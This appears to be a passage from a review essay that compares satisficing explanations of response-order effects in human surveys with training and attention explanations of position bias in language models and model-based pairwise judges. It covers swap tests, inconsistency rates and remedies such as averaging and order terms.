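Both studies found average effects of two or three points, compared with almost 12 for the qualities at the ends of the 1984 card. The theory predicts bigger effects from long lists. However, the 1984 question also required three choices and had no obvious right answer for most people, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of list length.

### Explanations that don't need saved effort

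People could favour early or late options for reasons other than saving effort. Krosnick and Alwin discuss several possible reasons, and their original theory combined satisficing with some of them.

In telephone polls, memory limits could explain recency effects instead of satisficing, because a listener who has forgotten the first option can't choose it, however hard they try. Krosnick and Alwin note that memory should favour both ends of a long spoken list, because people are more likely to store the first items in long-term memory and still have the last ones in short-term memory. Memory can't explain the 1984 results, since respondents had the card in front of them. It also doesn't easily explain one of the Gallup results. Working memory declines in old age, yet the average recency effect was 2.1 points for people aged 65 and over and 2.2 for everyone younger. However, difficult wording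 increased the effect more among older respondents, so memory may still matter when the options are long sentences.

Early options can also set a standard of comparison. A respondent who reads "has good manners" first may judge the other 12 qualities against it, or may read the rest of the card with a well-behaved child in mind. This produces a primacy effect even when the respondent reads every word. This explanation doesn't directly predict that the effect will shrink with education, but the 1984 data on that point were mixed. A better test would change only the first item on the card and see whether people judge the same later items differently.

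The most serious rival to satisficing as an explanation is that many people have no firm opinion to report. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people answer political questions from whatever ideas come to mind at that moment. An option's place in the list could influence which ideas come up. On this view, a respondent might think hard about a Supreme Court case and still give an answer that depends on the order, because they never formed an opinion to retrieve. Roberts (2017), in *Cognitive style, attitude importance and response quality*, describes weaker attitudes as less coherent, more changeable and more vulnerable to several kinds of response effect.

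Researchers still debate the roles of weak attitudes and satisficing, which are difficult to separate because they predict effects in many of the same people. Respondents who know little about the Supreme Court probably have weaker opinions on its cases and also find the questions harder. Jenke and King (2026), in the appendix to a paper on who is to blame for unstable survey answers, report that preoccupied respondents gave less stable answers. They tried and failed to control mind wandering experimentally, so whether inattention causes the instability remains an open question.

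### Inferring satisficing from its supposed effects

Researchers usually infer satisficing from an order effect or a row of identical ratings, and rarely observe respondents saving effort. The argument is circular if they then use satisficing to explain the same order effect.

Roberts and colleagues make a version of this charge. Very few of the articles they reviewed measured satisficing directly. When a study failed to find the predicted effects, researchers tended to conclude that satisficing was not happening in that survey rather than that the theory was wrong. The reviewers saw "little appetite" for trying to falsify the theory.

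In the Gallup study, some questions sounded complete before respondents heard the options, such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" These produced about 1.5 points less recency than questions that told people to wait for the options. Holbrook and colleagues point out that respondents may have satisficed less. Or they may have satisficed just as much, with some settling for the first option and others for the last, so that the two effects cancelled out. Because satisficing can explain primacy, recency and no effect, testing it requires independent evidence of respondents' effort.

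The charge is fair, but the theory still makes testable claims about who should show order effects and on which questions. Its claim about education, for example, turned out to be false for Supreme Court cases. Roberts and colleagues counted how many articles reported at least one significant result for or against the theory. They did not separately count articles with no significant result for a given sign.

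| Supposed sign of satisficing | Articles that examined it | Reported support | Reported a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-order effects | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| "Don't know" answers | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Agreeing with statements | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| Identical ratings | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Speed of answering | 20 | 10 | 8 |

Order effects are among the better-supported parts of the theory. The results for speed are more worrying, since response time is the table's closest measure of effort. Journals' preference for positive results may also have inflated the supporting counts. The formula multiplies its terms, so they should interact, but only 32 of the 64 articles that examined more than one term reported a significant interaction.

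Some apparent signs of satisficing may not indicate low effort. For example, people often round numerical answers to a multiple of five or ten, and *Response heaping in interviewer-administered surveys* (2014) concluded that for some questions this rounding may reflect more thoughtful answering and produce better data. People may also agree with statements out of politeness, and "don't know" is the correct answer when they don't know.

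Eye tracking offers a more direct view of how people answer. Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2008), in *Eye-Tracking Data*, recorded where people looked during a web survey. Respondents spent more time on the first few options than on the last ones, and were reluctant to read definitions that took only a click to open. Some people took many more of these shortcuts than others. This is good evidence that respondents limit how much they read, but it doesn't show that their answers are worse as a result. For example, a voter who already knows that crime is her main concern, and finds it second on the list, has no reason to read the remaining eight options.

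Other researchers use trap questions, which hide an instruction in the text, such as "ignore the question and tick the third box". These identify careless readers without relying on order effects, and removing people who fail can make a survey's estimates more reliable. Trap questions may also make respondents pay more attention to later questions, and so change the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

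The strongest evidence would come from changing respondents' effort directly. Krosnick and Alwin suggested telling respondents that a question is difficult and needs extra concentration. If order effects occur because respondents are saving effort, this instruction should reduce them, but it should do much less for respondents who have no opinion to retrieve. Much of the research on motivation doesn't test this. Of the 57 articles in the review that studied motivation, 39 found a significant effect, but the most common measure was whether the topic mattered to the respondent personally. People who care about a topic also tend to have firmer opinions about it, so that measure can't distinguish satisficing from weak attitudes. Only eight of the articles examined whether respondents were accountable for their answers, and four examined whether they were paid.

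## Whether satisficing or training better explains position bias in models

Satisficing theory holds that survey respondents save effort by settling for the first acceptable option on a list. Researchers have used the theory to explain position bias in language models, and it fits part of the evidence, but it is less clear what effort a model would save. A rival explanation is that models acquire the bias in training, or from the way they process text, and that effort has nothing to do with it.

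### What satisficing could mean in a model

*Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) lists position and token bias as the counterpart of response-order effects, because people and models can both give answers that seem sufficient without engaging much with the question.

The best argument for satisficing is that comparing options takes computation, and a model that has to answer at once may not have enough of it to compare two difficult options properly. Its answer then depends on something easier to compute, such as which option came first. If so, position bias should be larger for hard questions and weak models, and smaller when a model can reason first. These are Krosnick's conditions for satisficing, but testing them in models requires an equivalent for each of his terms.

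| Term | Possible equivalent in a model | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Error rate on similar questions, or the steps needed to compare the options | Value questions have no answer key |
| Ability | Size, or accuracy on related tasks | Larger models also had different training |
| Motivation | Points, stakes, or an instruction to take care | May change the answer without changing the effort |
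| Effort | Length of the reasoning before the answer | Undefined if the model writes no reasoning |

Researchers can call an exam question hard if models often get it wrong, but a value question may seem hard just because its options are nearly equal in value. Such near ties could produce order effects whether or not the model was saving effort.

Effort is easiest to define for models that write out their reasoning, because researchers can count the tokens. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people and six reasoning models judged posts for content moderation. People took longer, and the models wrote longer reasoning, when they couldn't settle the choice by noticing that only one post contained an offensive epithet. This is decent evidence that reasoning length rises with difficulty, much as response time does in people.

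*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) is less encouraging. It gave reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions worth different numbers of points, with a tighter budget in the longer exams. Models put more effort into harder questions, but the correlation between difficulty and effort fell from 0.33 in the shortest exam to 0.11 in the longest, where rationing mattered most. They apparently kept working once they had started a hard question, but did not reserve any of the budget for it beforehand. Points are the obvious equivalent of motivation, yet their correlation with effort was only between 0.00 and 0.11. A question's position had a much stronger correlation with effort, −0.48 in the longest exam, with later questions getting less. This looks a little like fatigue in a human respondent, although a budget that is running out would also explain it.

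*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) measured effort differently, by having a judge rate finished answers on seven dimensions, including effort and engagement. That may work for an essay, but a judge can't rate the effort behind a one-letter answer. Inferring low effort from a poor answer would also repeat the circular reasoning that critics find in the research on humans.

Many value surveys ask the model to answer immediately with the letter of an option. The model runs the whole prompt through all of its layers to produce that one token. It can't skip the last few options to save time, and a difficult list takes almost exactly as much computation as an easy list of the same length. The model therefore can't satisfice in Simon's literal sense in this setting, because it can't stop searching at the first option that is good enough.

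A defender of the satisficing explanation could reply that effort means the share of the model's fixed computation that goes into comparing the options. That may be reasonable, but to test it, researchers would have to measure the comparison inside the model without relying on the order effect.

### Label preferences, attention and training

The training account doesn't need a measure of effort. After testing 20 models on exam questions, Zheng and colleagues proposed its simplest version in 2023, in which the model has a prior preference for certain label tokens. When they gave LLaMA-30B a set of 1,000 questions, with the correct answers split evenly among four letters, it chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%.

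They describe the model's answer as a product of two parts:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option behind the letter)

The symbol ∝ means that the products need rescaling to sum to one. Suppose a model's prior is 70% for "A" and 30% for "B", and its belief is 60% for option X and 40% for option Y. When X is labeled A, the products for X and Y are 0.42 and 0.12, so the model chooses X 78% of the time. When X is labeled B, they are 0.18 and 0.28, so it chooses X 39% of the time. In log-odds, this becomes the flip-pair equations, with the prior as the order term.

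Zheng and colleagues estimated a model's prior preference for each option letter by rearranging the options on a small share of the questions, such as 5%. They then divided this prior out of the model's answer probabilities on the remaining questions. The estimate transferred fairly well between subject areas, which suggests that the bias is a stable property of the model. However, the prior also includes any preference for a position in the list, because the letters stay in alphabetical order.

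A model's preference for certain positions could come from its architecture. Most language models use causal attention, which lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that this favours the start of a text, because early tokens feed into the representations of later ones and their influence accumulates as deeper layers draw on those representations again. Many models also encode the distance between tokens in a way that gives nearby ones more weight, which favours the end of the text and partly offsets the first effect.

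Training can also produce both patterns. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models trained to recall the whole list in any order tended to begin with the first item. Those trained to recall only the last one to seven items did better on items near the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks remembered the two ends of the list better than the middle. The larger Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it tended to start from either end.

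Salvatore and colleagues then tested what caused the primacy effect. An older type of network that also processes text in order showed the effect, but T5, whose encoder can use context from both directions, did not. In the transformer models, the first tokens received a large share of the attention despite carrying little meaning. Disrupting this pattern removed the primacy effect and impaired recall of the whole list, but left recall of the last items intact.

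These are good causal experiments, because the researchers changed the training task or the attention pattern and saw the bias change. They show that ordinary demands on memory can create primacy and recency effects without any motive to save work. But recalling a list is a different task from choosing an option, so the experiments don't show whether the same mechanism makes a model prefer the first policy on a questionnaire.

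The training account also has a weakness, since it can fit almost any result. Zheng and colleagues expected some answer letters to be more common in the training data, yet models from one family, trained on the same data, did not share a consistent bias. They suggest that the bias comes from a complex interaction between the data, its order, model size and other settings. This may well be true, but we can't use it to predict which letter a new model will favour.

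### Whether models respond like people

If models satisfice as people do, changes to a question that affect hurried respondents should affect models in the same way. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on nine models in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, using opinion questions from Pew. They reversed the options, reworded questions to invite agreement, and made three other changes known to affect people. They also added typing errors, which people mostly ignore.

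No model matched the human pattern on all five changes, and every model was significantly affected by some of the typing errors. Satisficing can't easily explain the second result, since a respondent who skims should be less affected by a misspelled word.

The tendency to agree with statements and order effects are both signs of weak satisficing, so they should tend to occur in the same respondents. The table shows whether each model's answers shifted significantly in the same direction as people's, which for written lists is toward the earlier options (primacy).

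| Model | Agreeing with statements | Response order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Human direction | Human direction |
| Llama 2 13B | Opposite | Human direction |
| Llama 2 70B | Human direction | Human direction |
| Llama 2 7B chat | No clear effect | Opposite |
| Llama 2 13B chat | No clear effect | Opposite |
| Llama 2 70B chat | Human direction | No clear effect |
| Solar | Human direction | Opposite |
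| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Human direction | No clear effect |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Human direction | Opposite |

Only two of the nine models show both signs in the human direction. If recency also counts as satisficing, as it does in the theory for spoken questions, the number rises to four. Nine related models are not enough to decide the question, but the table gives little support for a common cause.

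Tjuatja and colleagues also checked whether models were easier to sway when they were less certain, as people are, and found that most were not. For option order, the two smallest base models were swayed more when they were more certain, with correlations of −0.85 and −0.78 between uncertainty and the size of the effect. A preference for one letter would produce this pattern, because a model that nearly always answers "A" looks very certain, but the option it chooses changes completely when the order does. In the six tuned models the correlations were positive, as in people, but none was above 0.37.

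In a follow-up study, *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to nine models. Each model answered the original and ten kinds of altered version of each question, 25 times per version. All nine models chose an option more often when it was last than when it was first, by between 5% and about 2,000%.

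Other signs of satisficing did not follow the same pattern. Adding a middle option consistently moved the larger models towards the centre of the scale, while the smaller ones moved inconsistently or not at all. Removing "don't know" moved some of the smaller models weakly towards the centre and hardly changed the larger ones. If a single tendency to satisfice caused all these effects, they should follow the same pattern across models, although preferring the middle can also be a reasonable response to a vague question.

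Rupprecht and colleagues also tried something close to a motivation test, telling models that the answer was very important to their research and that they had better not refuse. Larger models refused slightly less or didn't change, and two Chinese models refused more. The researchers did not combine this message with reversed options, so we can't tell whether a more "motivated" model has a smaller order effect. Zheng and colleagues came closer to testing this in 2023, when they told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly. The imbalance between letters rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

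### Size and reasoning

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of ability and effort. The test covered eight models, from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4 with 1.6 trillion, and placed the correct answer to every exam question under A, B, C and D in turn. The table gives the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst letter, in percentage points.

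| Model | Answers at once | Sees five examples, answers at once | Reasons step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that size and step-by-step reasoning both reduce the bias. The evidence is stronger for reasoning. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the bias in six of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 was not one of the six, but it was less biased in its built-in reasoning mode than in its standard mode. Larger models were not always less biased. When models answered immediately, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and DeepSeek-V4 were both more biased than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

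Both accounts predict this general decline. On the satisficing view, the comparison is easier for a capable model, and reasoning is extra effort. On the training view, the label preference can stay the same but affect answers less as the model's belief about the content becomes firmer. With the earlier prior of 70% for "A", moving option X from A to B lowers its share by 39 points when the belief in X is 60%, but by only 9 points, from 98% to 89%, when the belief is 95%.

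Position bias was also larger in other languages. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap for Qwen3 32B was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. The satisficing explanation is that Arabic questions are harder for the model, and the training explanation is that it saw less Arabic. Neither easily explains why GPT-5.2's gap was larger in Chinese (20.8 points) than in Arabic (6.0).

Unlike exam questions, questions about preferences have no correct answer for reasoning to find. Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing an investment. With this change, Llama 3.1 8B's pull towards the first option rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds. Its sensitivity to the investments also rose, so the fair comparison is how much extra return the pull could outweigh, which grew from about 4.5 percentage points to about 14. The pull grew on this measure in all four models.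 In Qwen3 8B, the only one of the four in the table above, it also switched to the second option.

Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise the bias or create a new one. For example, a model that discusses option A first may commit to A before it gets to B. This is a problem for satisficing theory, which gives no obvious reason why more thought would lead to more bias. But the models were small, and prompting a model to explain its choice may produce worse reasoning than special training does.

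Won and colleagues report better results for models with such training. Sonnet 5 locked on half of their value dilemmas through the command-line tool, on 28% through the direct connection and on 17% with reasoning enabled. But the amount of reasoning did not predict the number of locks across models. In a later batch with reasoning enabled, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 each locked on four of the 18 dilemmas, although Opus reasoned on only about a fifth of draws and Sonnet on almost all. A model that is undecided on most of the dilemmas might lock on four by chance, so this comparison is weak evidence against the effort explanation. It does show that enabling reasoning is a poor way to control how much a model reasons.

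### Which end of the list

Satisficing theory predicts primacy when people read a list and recency when they hear one. A model processes a prompt in order, like a listener, but can still draw on the first option when it answers, like a reader looking back at a card. The theory therefore makes no clear prediction for models until researchers decide whether models are more like readers or listeners, and deciding after seeing the results would make the theory untestable.

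Whichever explanation we choose, some models show the opposite bias. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) tested a small version of Google's Gemma 4 with two documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". The study crossed document order with the recommended word to cancel out any preference for a particular word. The model favoured the first document in all ten versions of the test. The bias ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 in log-odds, which would turn an even choice into a 54% to 71% chance of choosing the first document.

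Those versions differed only in the wording of the documents and their headings. The bias was stronger when the two documents were identical except for the recommended word. That would fit satisficing if identical wording makes the sources harder to tell apart, but it could equally result from how attention handles repeated text. Fitch tested 13 pairs of words in one model on a task of choosing between sources, so the result may not apply to lists of opinions.

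In Buchanan and Foster's investment task, a larger version of Gemma 4 was the only one of seven open models that leaned towards the second option. It is hard to say whether size, training or the task made the difference. But none of the nine models in Rupprecht and colleagues' survey favoured the first option, which rules out a general rule that models favour it as people tend to when they read the options from a card.

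Tjuatja and colleagues' data contain a cleaner comparison. The Llama 2 chat models are the base models with further training to follow instructions and satisfy human raters. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the order effect went from 45.8 before this training to −9.3 after it. For Solar, another tuned version of Llama 2, the effect was −9.7, compared with 5.1 for its base model. The paper's formula leaves some doubt about which sign means primacy, but the effect changed direction under either reading. Only the training changed, while the architecture and the computation behind each answer stayed the same.

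Extra training doesn't always have this effect. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* found no systematic difference in order effects between a small model told to play a member of a group and versions fine-tuned to represent such groups. It attributes the effects to their shared base model.

Buchanan and Foster also report a result that neither account explains well. Qwen3 8B had a pull of 0.30 towards the first option on one set of investment choices, but a pull of about 1 towards the second on choices drawn at random from the same range of investments. The model, prompt and labels were the same. Neither a habit of stopping early nor a fixed preference for the letter A should reverse because the returns and risks are different.

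### Longer lists and closer options

Longer lists should increase order effects if people stop once they find an acceptable option. Rupprecht and colleagues found that nearly all their models were less stable on longer scales, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the main exception. But they counted a question as stable only if the model gave exactly the same distribution of answers before and after a change. Ten options allow many more small differences than four, so stability would fall even if the bias stayed the same. They also measured stability across several kinds of change, including misspellings. Zheng and colleagues varied the number of options from two to five, but mainly to check that removing the option letters still helped. Whether a longer list itself strengthens position bias in models is still largely untested.

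There is much better evidence on how the closeness of the options affects the bias. Buchanan and Foster sorted investment choices into three types and counted how often seven open models picked the same position in both orders. The models never did so in 1,260 comparisons where one investment had a higher return and lower risk. They did so 14% of the time when a higher return came with higher risk, and 42% of the time when the researchers had matched the two investments in estimated value. The bias therefore also appears when the investments differ, although the paper's main text gives the impression that it appears only when they are identical.

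Krosnick and Alwin expected the same pattern in people, but a fixed pull toward one position would also produce it. Random answers would land on the same position about half the time, so the 42% alone can't show that position decided those choices. The steady rise across the three types is good evidence about when order matters, but it is almost no evidence about whether satisficing or training causes the effect.

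### Evidence that separates the accounts

The best evidence that a model prefers certain labels is a bias that stays with a letter when the letter moves to a different position. Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that "A" could mark any position, and measured how unevenly GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised correct answers under the four letters. If the model had been favouring positions, the unevenness between letters should have largely disappeared, but it fell only from 5.5 to 5.1 percentage points. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its answer, the unevenness fell to 1.0.

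Reading from the top and stopping early can't explain this result, since the letters were no longer in order. If an undecided model falls back on a favourite letter, like a student who guesses C, that could still be called satisficing. But saving effort would explain only why the model guesses, and its choice of letter would still come from training. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, small models switched from "A" to "I" when "I" became a label, which also fits a preference for common tokens.

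A preference for certain labels doesn't explain all of the bias. LLaMA-30B and several other models were still clearly biased after Zheng and colleagues removed the letters, and for two Llama 2 models the bias grew slightly on some exams. Removing the letters also meant scoring the open models by the probability of each option's full text, so some of the change may come from the new scoring method. Zheng and colleagues concluded that position bias exists but is irregular, though the models they tested are old.

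The worked examples in Li and colleagues' study also count against satisficing. Showing a respondent five solved questions should make the task clearer and, if anything, reduce satisficing. In Qwen3 1.7B, it raised the gap between letters from 15.3 to 56.9 points, and the gap also grew in two other models. Li and colleagues suspect that the examples may have used some answer letters more than others. If so, the models picked up a letter preference from the prompt. They did not test examples with balanced letters, which would be a simple way to check.

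Experiments that change training directly provide more convincing evidence. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to be almost indifferent to risk. The model chose the first option 57.3% of the time under their first training objective, but 49.9% of the time under a revised objective with more training data, which left no detectable position bias. Each answer still took one pass through the same network, so training removed the bias without increasing the computation available for each answer. This doesn't prove that training caused the bias in the first place.

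Satisficing is more useful for describing position bias than for explaining its cause. The bias tends to appear on close choices, in weaker models, and often when there is no time to reason. A researcher planning a survey can use this pattern to decide which questions need the most careful counterbalancing. The causal claim is stronger: the bias exists because the model did less work than it could have. That claim has no clear meaning yet for immediate answers, and the effects of shuffled letters and further training are easier to explain without it.

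Satisficing is at least a coherent explanation for position bias in reasoning models, because they can stop reasoning early. Both accounts could then be right. A developer that penalises long reasoning during training might teach a model to stop before it has compared the options. The bias would then originate in training, even though its immediate cause would be saving effort.

### An experiment that could decide

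None of these studies varied difficulty, closeness, labels and reasoning together, so an effect attributed to one of them could always be due to another. A better experiment would test every combination of the four.

Researchers could control how close the two options are by offering a choice between a car and a sum of money. For each model, they would first find the sum at which it chooses each option about equally often, then test one sum near that point and one far from it.

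The questions have to vary in difficulty while the options keep the same value. One way is to describe $3,000 as twelve payments of $250, all made today, so that the model has to calculate the total. The easy version should be just as long, since length alone could affect attention.

There could be three label conditions: A and B, two about equally common letters such as R and S, and no labels. Each item needs four forms for each pair of labels, to cross position with label, and two forms without labels.

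The experiment should use four levels of reasoning: none, short, long, and a passage of irrelevant text as long as the short reasoning. The irrelevant text shows whether reasoning helps because of its content or only because it separates the answer from the list of options. Researchers should assign the level at random and check that the model complied, because a model that is free to reason or not may do so mainly on the hard items.

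Two levels of difficulty and two of closeness bring the design to 160 forms per item. Collecting ten answers per form for 200 items would take 320,000 calls, fewer than the verdicts Cai and colleagues analysed.

The main outcome should be the effects of position and label, measured in log-odds, because a constant bias changes more answers when the model is nearly indifferent between the options. When the model reasons before answering, researchers would have to estimate these effects from repeated final answers, since the model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the letter. The experiment should also vary model size to test Krosnick's prediction that difficulty matters most for weaker respondents.

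| Change | If saved effort is the cause | If a label preference is the cause | If causal attention is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder description, same value | Position term grows, most in weaker models | No change | No change |
| Options closer in value | Position term grows | More changed answers, same label term | More changed answers, same position term |
| Different labels or none | Little change | Label term changes or disappears | Little change |
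| Real reasoning | Position term shrinks | Fewer changed answers if preferences become firmer | Fewer changed answers if preferences become firmer |
| Irrelevant text | No change | No change | Position term may change |

The harder description is the most important test. If the position term grows when the arithmetic gets harder, and reasoning removes the increase but irrelevant text doesn't, satisficing would have the kind of support in models that it still mostly lacks in people. If harder arithmetic doesn't change the term but different labels do, there would be little reason to explain the bias by effort.

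## Position bias in model-based judges

Researchers can check a model-based judge's verdicts in a way they can't check answers about values, because they can give it pairs of answers and know in advance which one is correct. In pairwise judging, the judge reads a request and two candidate answers, then picks the better one. Developers use these verdicts to rank chatbots and train new models, so a judge that leans towards one slot (a candidate's place in the prompt) can affect both. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues documented this bias in 2023, and Peiyi Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that it could change model rankings, as Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) recount in *Will the Judge Flip?*

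The usual check is a swap test, which asks for a second verdict with the candidates' places exchanged. If the judge can't declare a tie, candidates X and Y can produce four outcomes:

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | Prefers X in both orders |
| Y | Y | Prefers Y in both orders |
| X | Y | Chooses the first slot twice |
| Y | X | Chooses the second slot twice |

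The last two outcomes are inconsistent. If a judge chooses the first slot twice on F pairs and the second slot twice on S pairs, out of N pairs in total, then

inconsistency rate = (F + S) / N

slot imbalance = share of verdicts for the first slot − 1/2 = (F − S) / 2N

A consistent pair gives one verdict to each slot, so it adds nothing to either measure. Inconsistent pairs always add to the inconsistency rate, but in the slot imbalance they can cancel out. Here are two imaginary judges with 100 pairs each:

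| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent pairs | 70 | 90 |
| First slot twice | 15 | 10 |
| Second slot twice | 15 | 0 |
| Verdicts for the first slot, out of 200 | 100 | 110 |
| Slot imbalance | 0 | 0.05 |
| Inconsistency rate | 30% | 10% |

Judge P has no average preference for either slot, but swapping the answers' positions changes its verdict three times as often as judge Q's. Its changes in opposite directions cancel in the average, as they do in a human split ballot. An average slot preference matters most when one system's answers always come first, but the inconsistency rate matters more to anyone relying on a single verdict.

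Some inconsistency may come from randomness rather than order. Shaik and colleagues tested this with four small open models, set to always choose the most likely next token. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, but swapping the candidates changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. Studies that randomize the order on every repeat can't separate the two causes. Yagubyan (2026) randomized the order this way for two OpenAI judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* and found that 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same pair.

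### Judges tested in 2026

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. Slot imbalance on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. For 17 of the judges, they also measured inconsistency on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a harder set where one answer is objectively correct. The table shows seven of these 17.

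| Judge | Imbalance, MT-Bench | Inconsistent, MT-Bench | Inconsistent, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B gave contradictory verdicts about equally often on MT-Bench, although Qwen's imbalance was almost ten times as large. Part of MiniMax's inconsistency may be noise, because when the test was repeated, verdicts from MiniMax and GPT-5.4-mini changed most often and Qwen's changed least often. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest imbalance, but it was not among the 17, so we don't know how often its verdicts contradict each other.

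The inconsistency rates are safer to compare than the imbalance figures. With two-way verdicts, the imbalance can't exceed half the inconsistency rate, but Qwen's imbalance of 0.192 is about twice that limit. MT-Bench allows ties, which may explain the excess. If a judge calls 20% of comparisons ties and splits the rest evenly between the two slots, the first slot wins 40% of the time, and the formula gives an imbalance of 0.10 even though the judge has no slot preference.

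*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimates an order term for three judges that compared summaries of the same text. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second slot, with a coefficient of −2.35, compared with −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The paper's formula counts the coefficient twice, so Haiku's preference for the second slot is about 4.7 on the log-odds scale used earlier for flip pairs. If two summaries were equally good and Haiku chose a winner, it would choose the second about 99% of the time. In the raw counts, Haiku's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons. It chose the second slot in both orders in 794 of these, and the first slot in both orders in one.

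Norman and colleagues found Haiku 4.5 much less biased on MT-Bench, where its judgments were inconsistent on 12.3% of pairs. The two studies used different prompts and material, and either difference could explain the gap. A judge's order term from one task is therefore a poor predictor of its bias on another.

### Ties, averages and order terms

Three remedies are common, and they can give quite different results. Suppose a judge that strongly favors the second slot compares systems X and Y in both orders on 100 questions. It picks X both times on 15 questions, Y both times on 5, and whichever system is in the second slot on the other 80. X therefore wins 15% of the time when it comes first and 95% when it comes second.

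| Remedy | X's share of wins |
|---|---|
| Treat inconsistent pairs as ties and drop them | 75% |
| Treat inconsistent pairs as ties worth half a win | 55% |
| Average the two orders | 55% |
| Model the order term | 65% |

Counting inconsistent pairs as ties assumes that the judge has no preference between the candidates. This is reasonable when position bias is weak, because only close pairs will flip. When the bias is strong, this method discards most of the data, here 80 of 100 questions, including many on which the judge may have had a mild preference. Dropping the ties also leaves mainly comparisons in which the judge has a strong preference, which can make X's lead look too large.

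A judge that gives the same verdict in both answer orders can still be wrong. Shaik and colleagues tested four judges on JudgeBench. The judges picked the correct answer on 60–69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same after the answers were swapped, compared with 47–51% of the pairs where it changed (counting only the verdict in the original order).

Averaging the two orders assumes only that both should count equally. With one verdict per order, it gives the same result as counting inconsistent pairs as half-wins, because each of those pairs gives one vote to each side. Averaging keeps more information if the judge reports probabilities or gives several verdicts per order. Cai and colleagues prove that, with a constant order term, averaging the exact probabilities always leaves the same candidate ahead. So averaging is fine for deciding which system a judge prefers, even though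 it shrinks the lead, as in the earlier flip pair.

Modelling the order term requires the strongest assumption, that position shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every pair, but it doesn't require showing every pair in both orders. Cai and colleagues tested this with five order-sensitive judges, including Haiku 4.5, on three sets of human preferences. They showed nearly all pairs in one fixed order and swapped only 5%. A method that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, and worse again when the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose by position alone. The versions with an order term stayed stable on all three sets.

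The constant-pull assumption fails for judge P in the earlier example. Judge P chose the first slot in both orders for 15 pairs and the second slot in both orders for another 15. These opposite biases cancel, so the model estimates an order term of zero and treats all 30 contradictions as noise. Researchers should therefore report the inconsistency rate whichever remedy they use.

Whether the judge may declare a tie also matters, because Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show how many pairs the judge considers equal. If X wins 60% of forced choices, the judge may consider no pairs equal, or it may consider half the pairs equal and choose X 60% of the time in both halves. In their simulation, estimates of the tie rate from forced choices were still badly biased after 1,000 comparisons.

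Scoring each answer separately avoids position bias, but it can reduce accuracy. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested this way was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when it scored research proposals one at a time than when it compared them in pairs.

### Close candidates and hard comparisons

Satisficing theory predicts more position bias when candidates are close in quality or hard to assess. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built two sets of comparisons from the same 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different ability each answered every question. In the hard set, one model wrote all six answers, so the answers were closer in quality.

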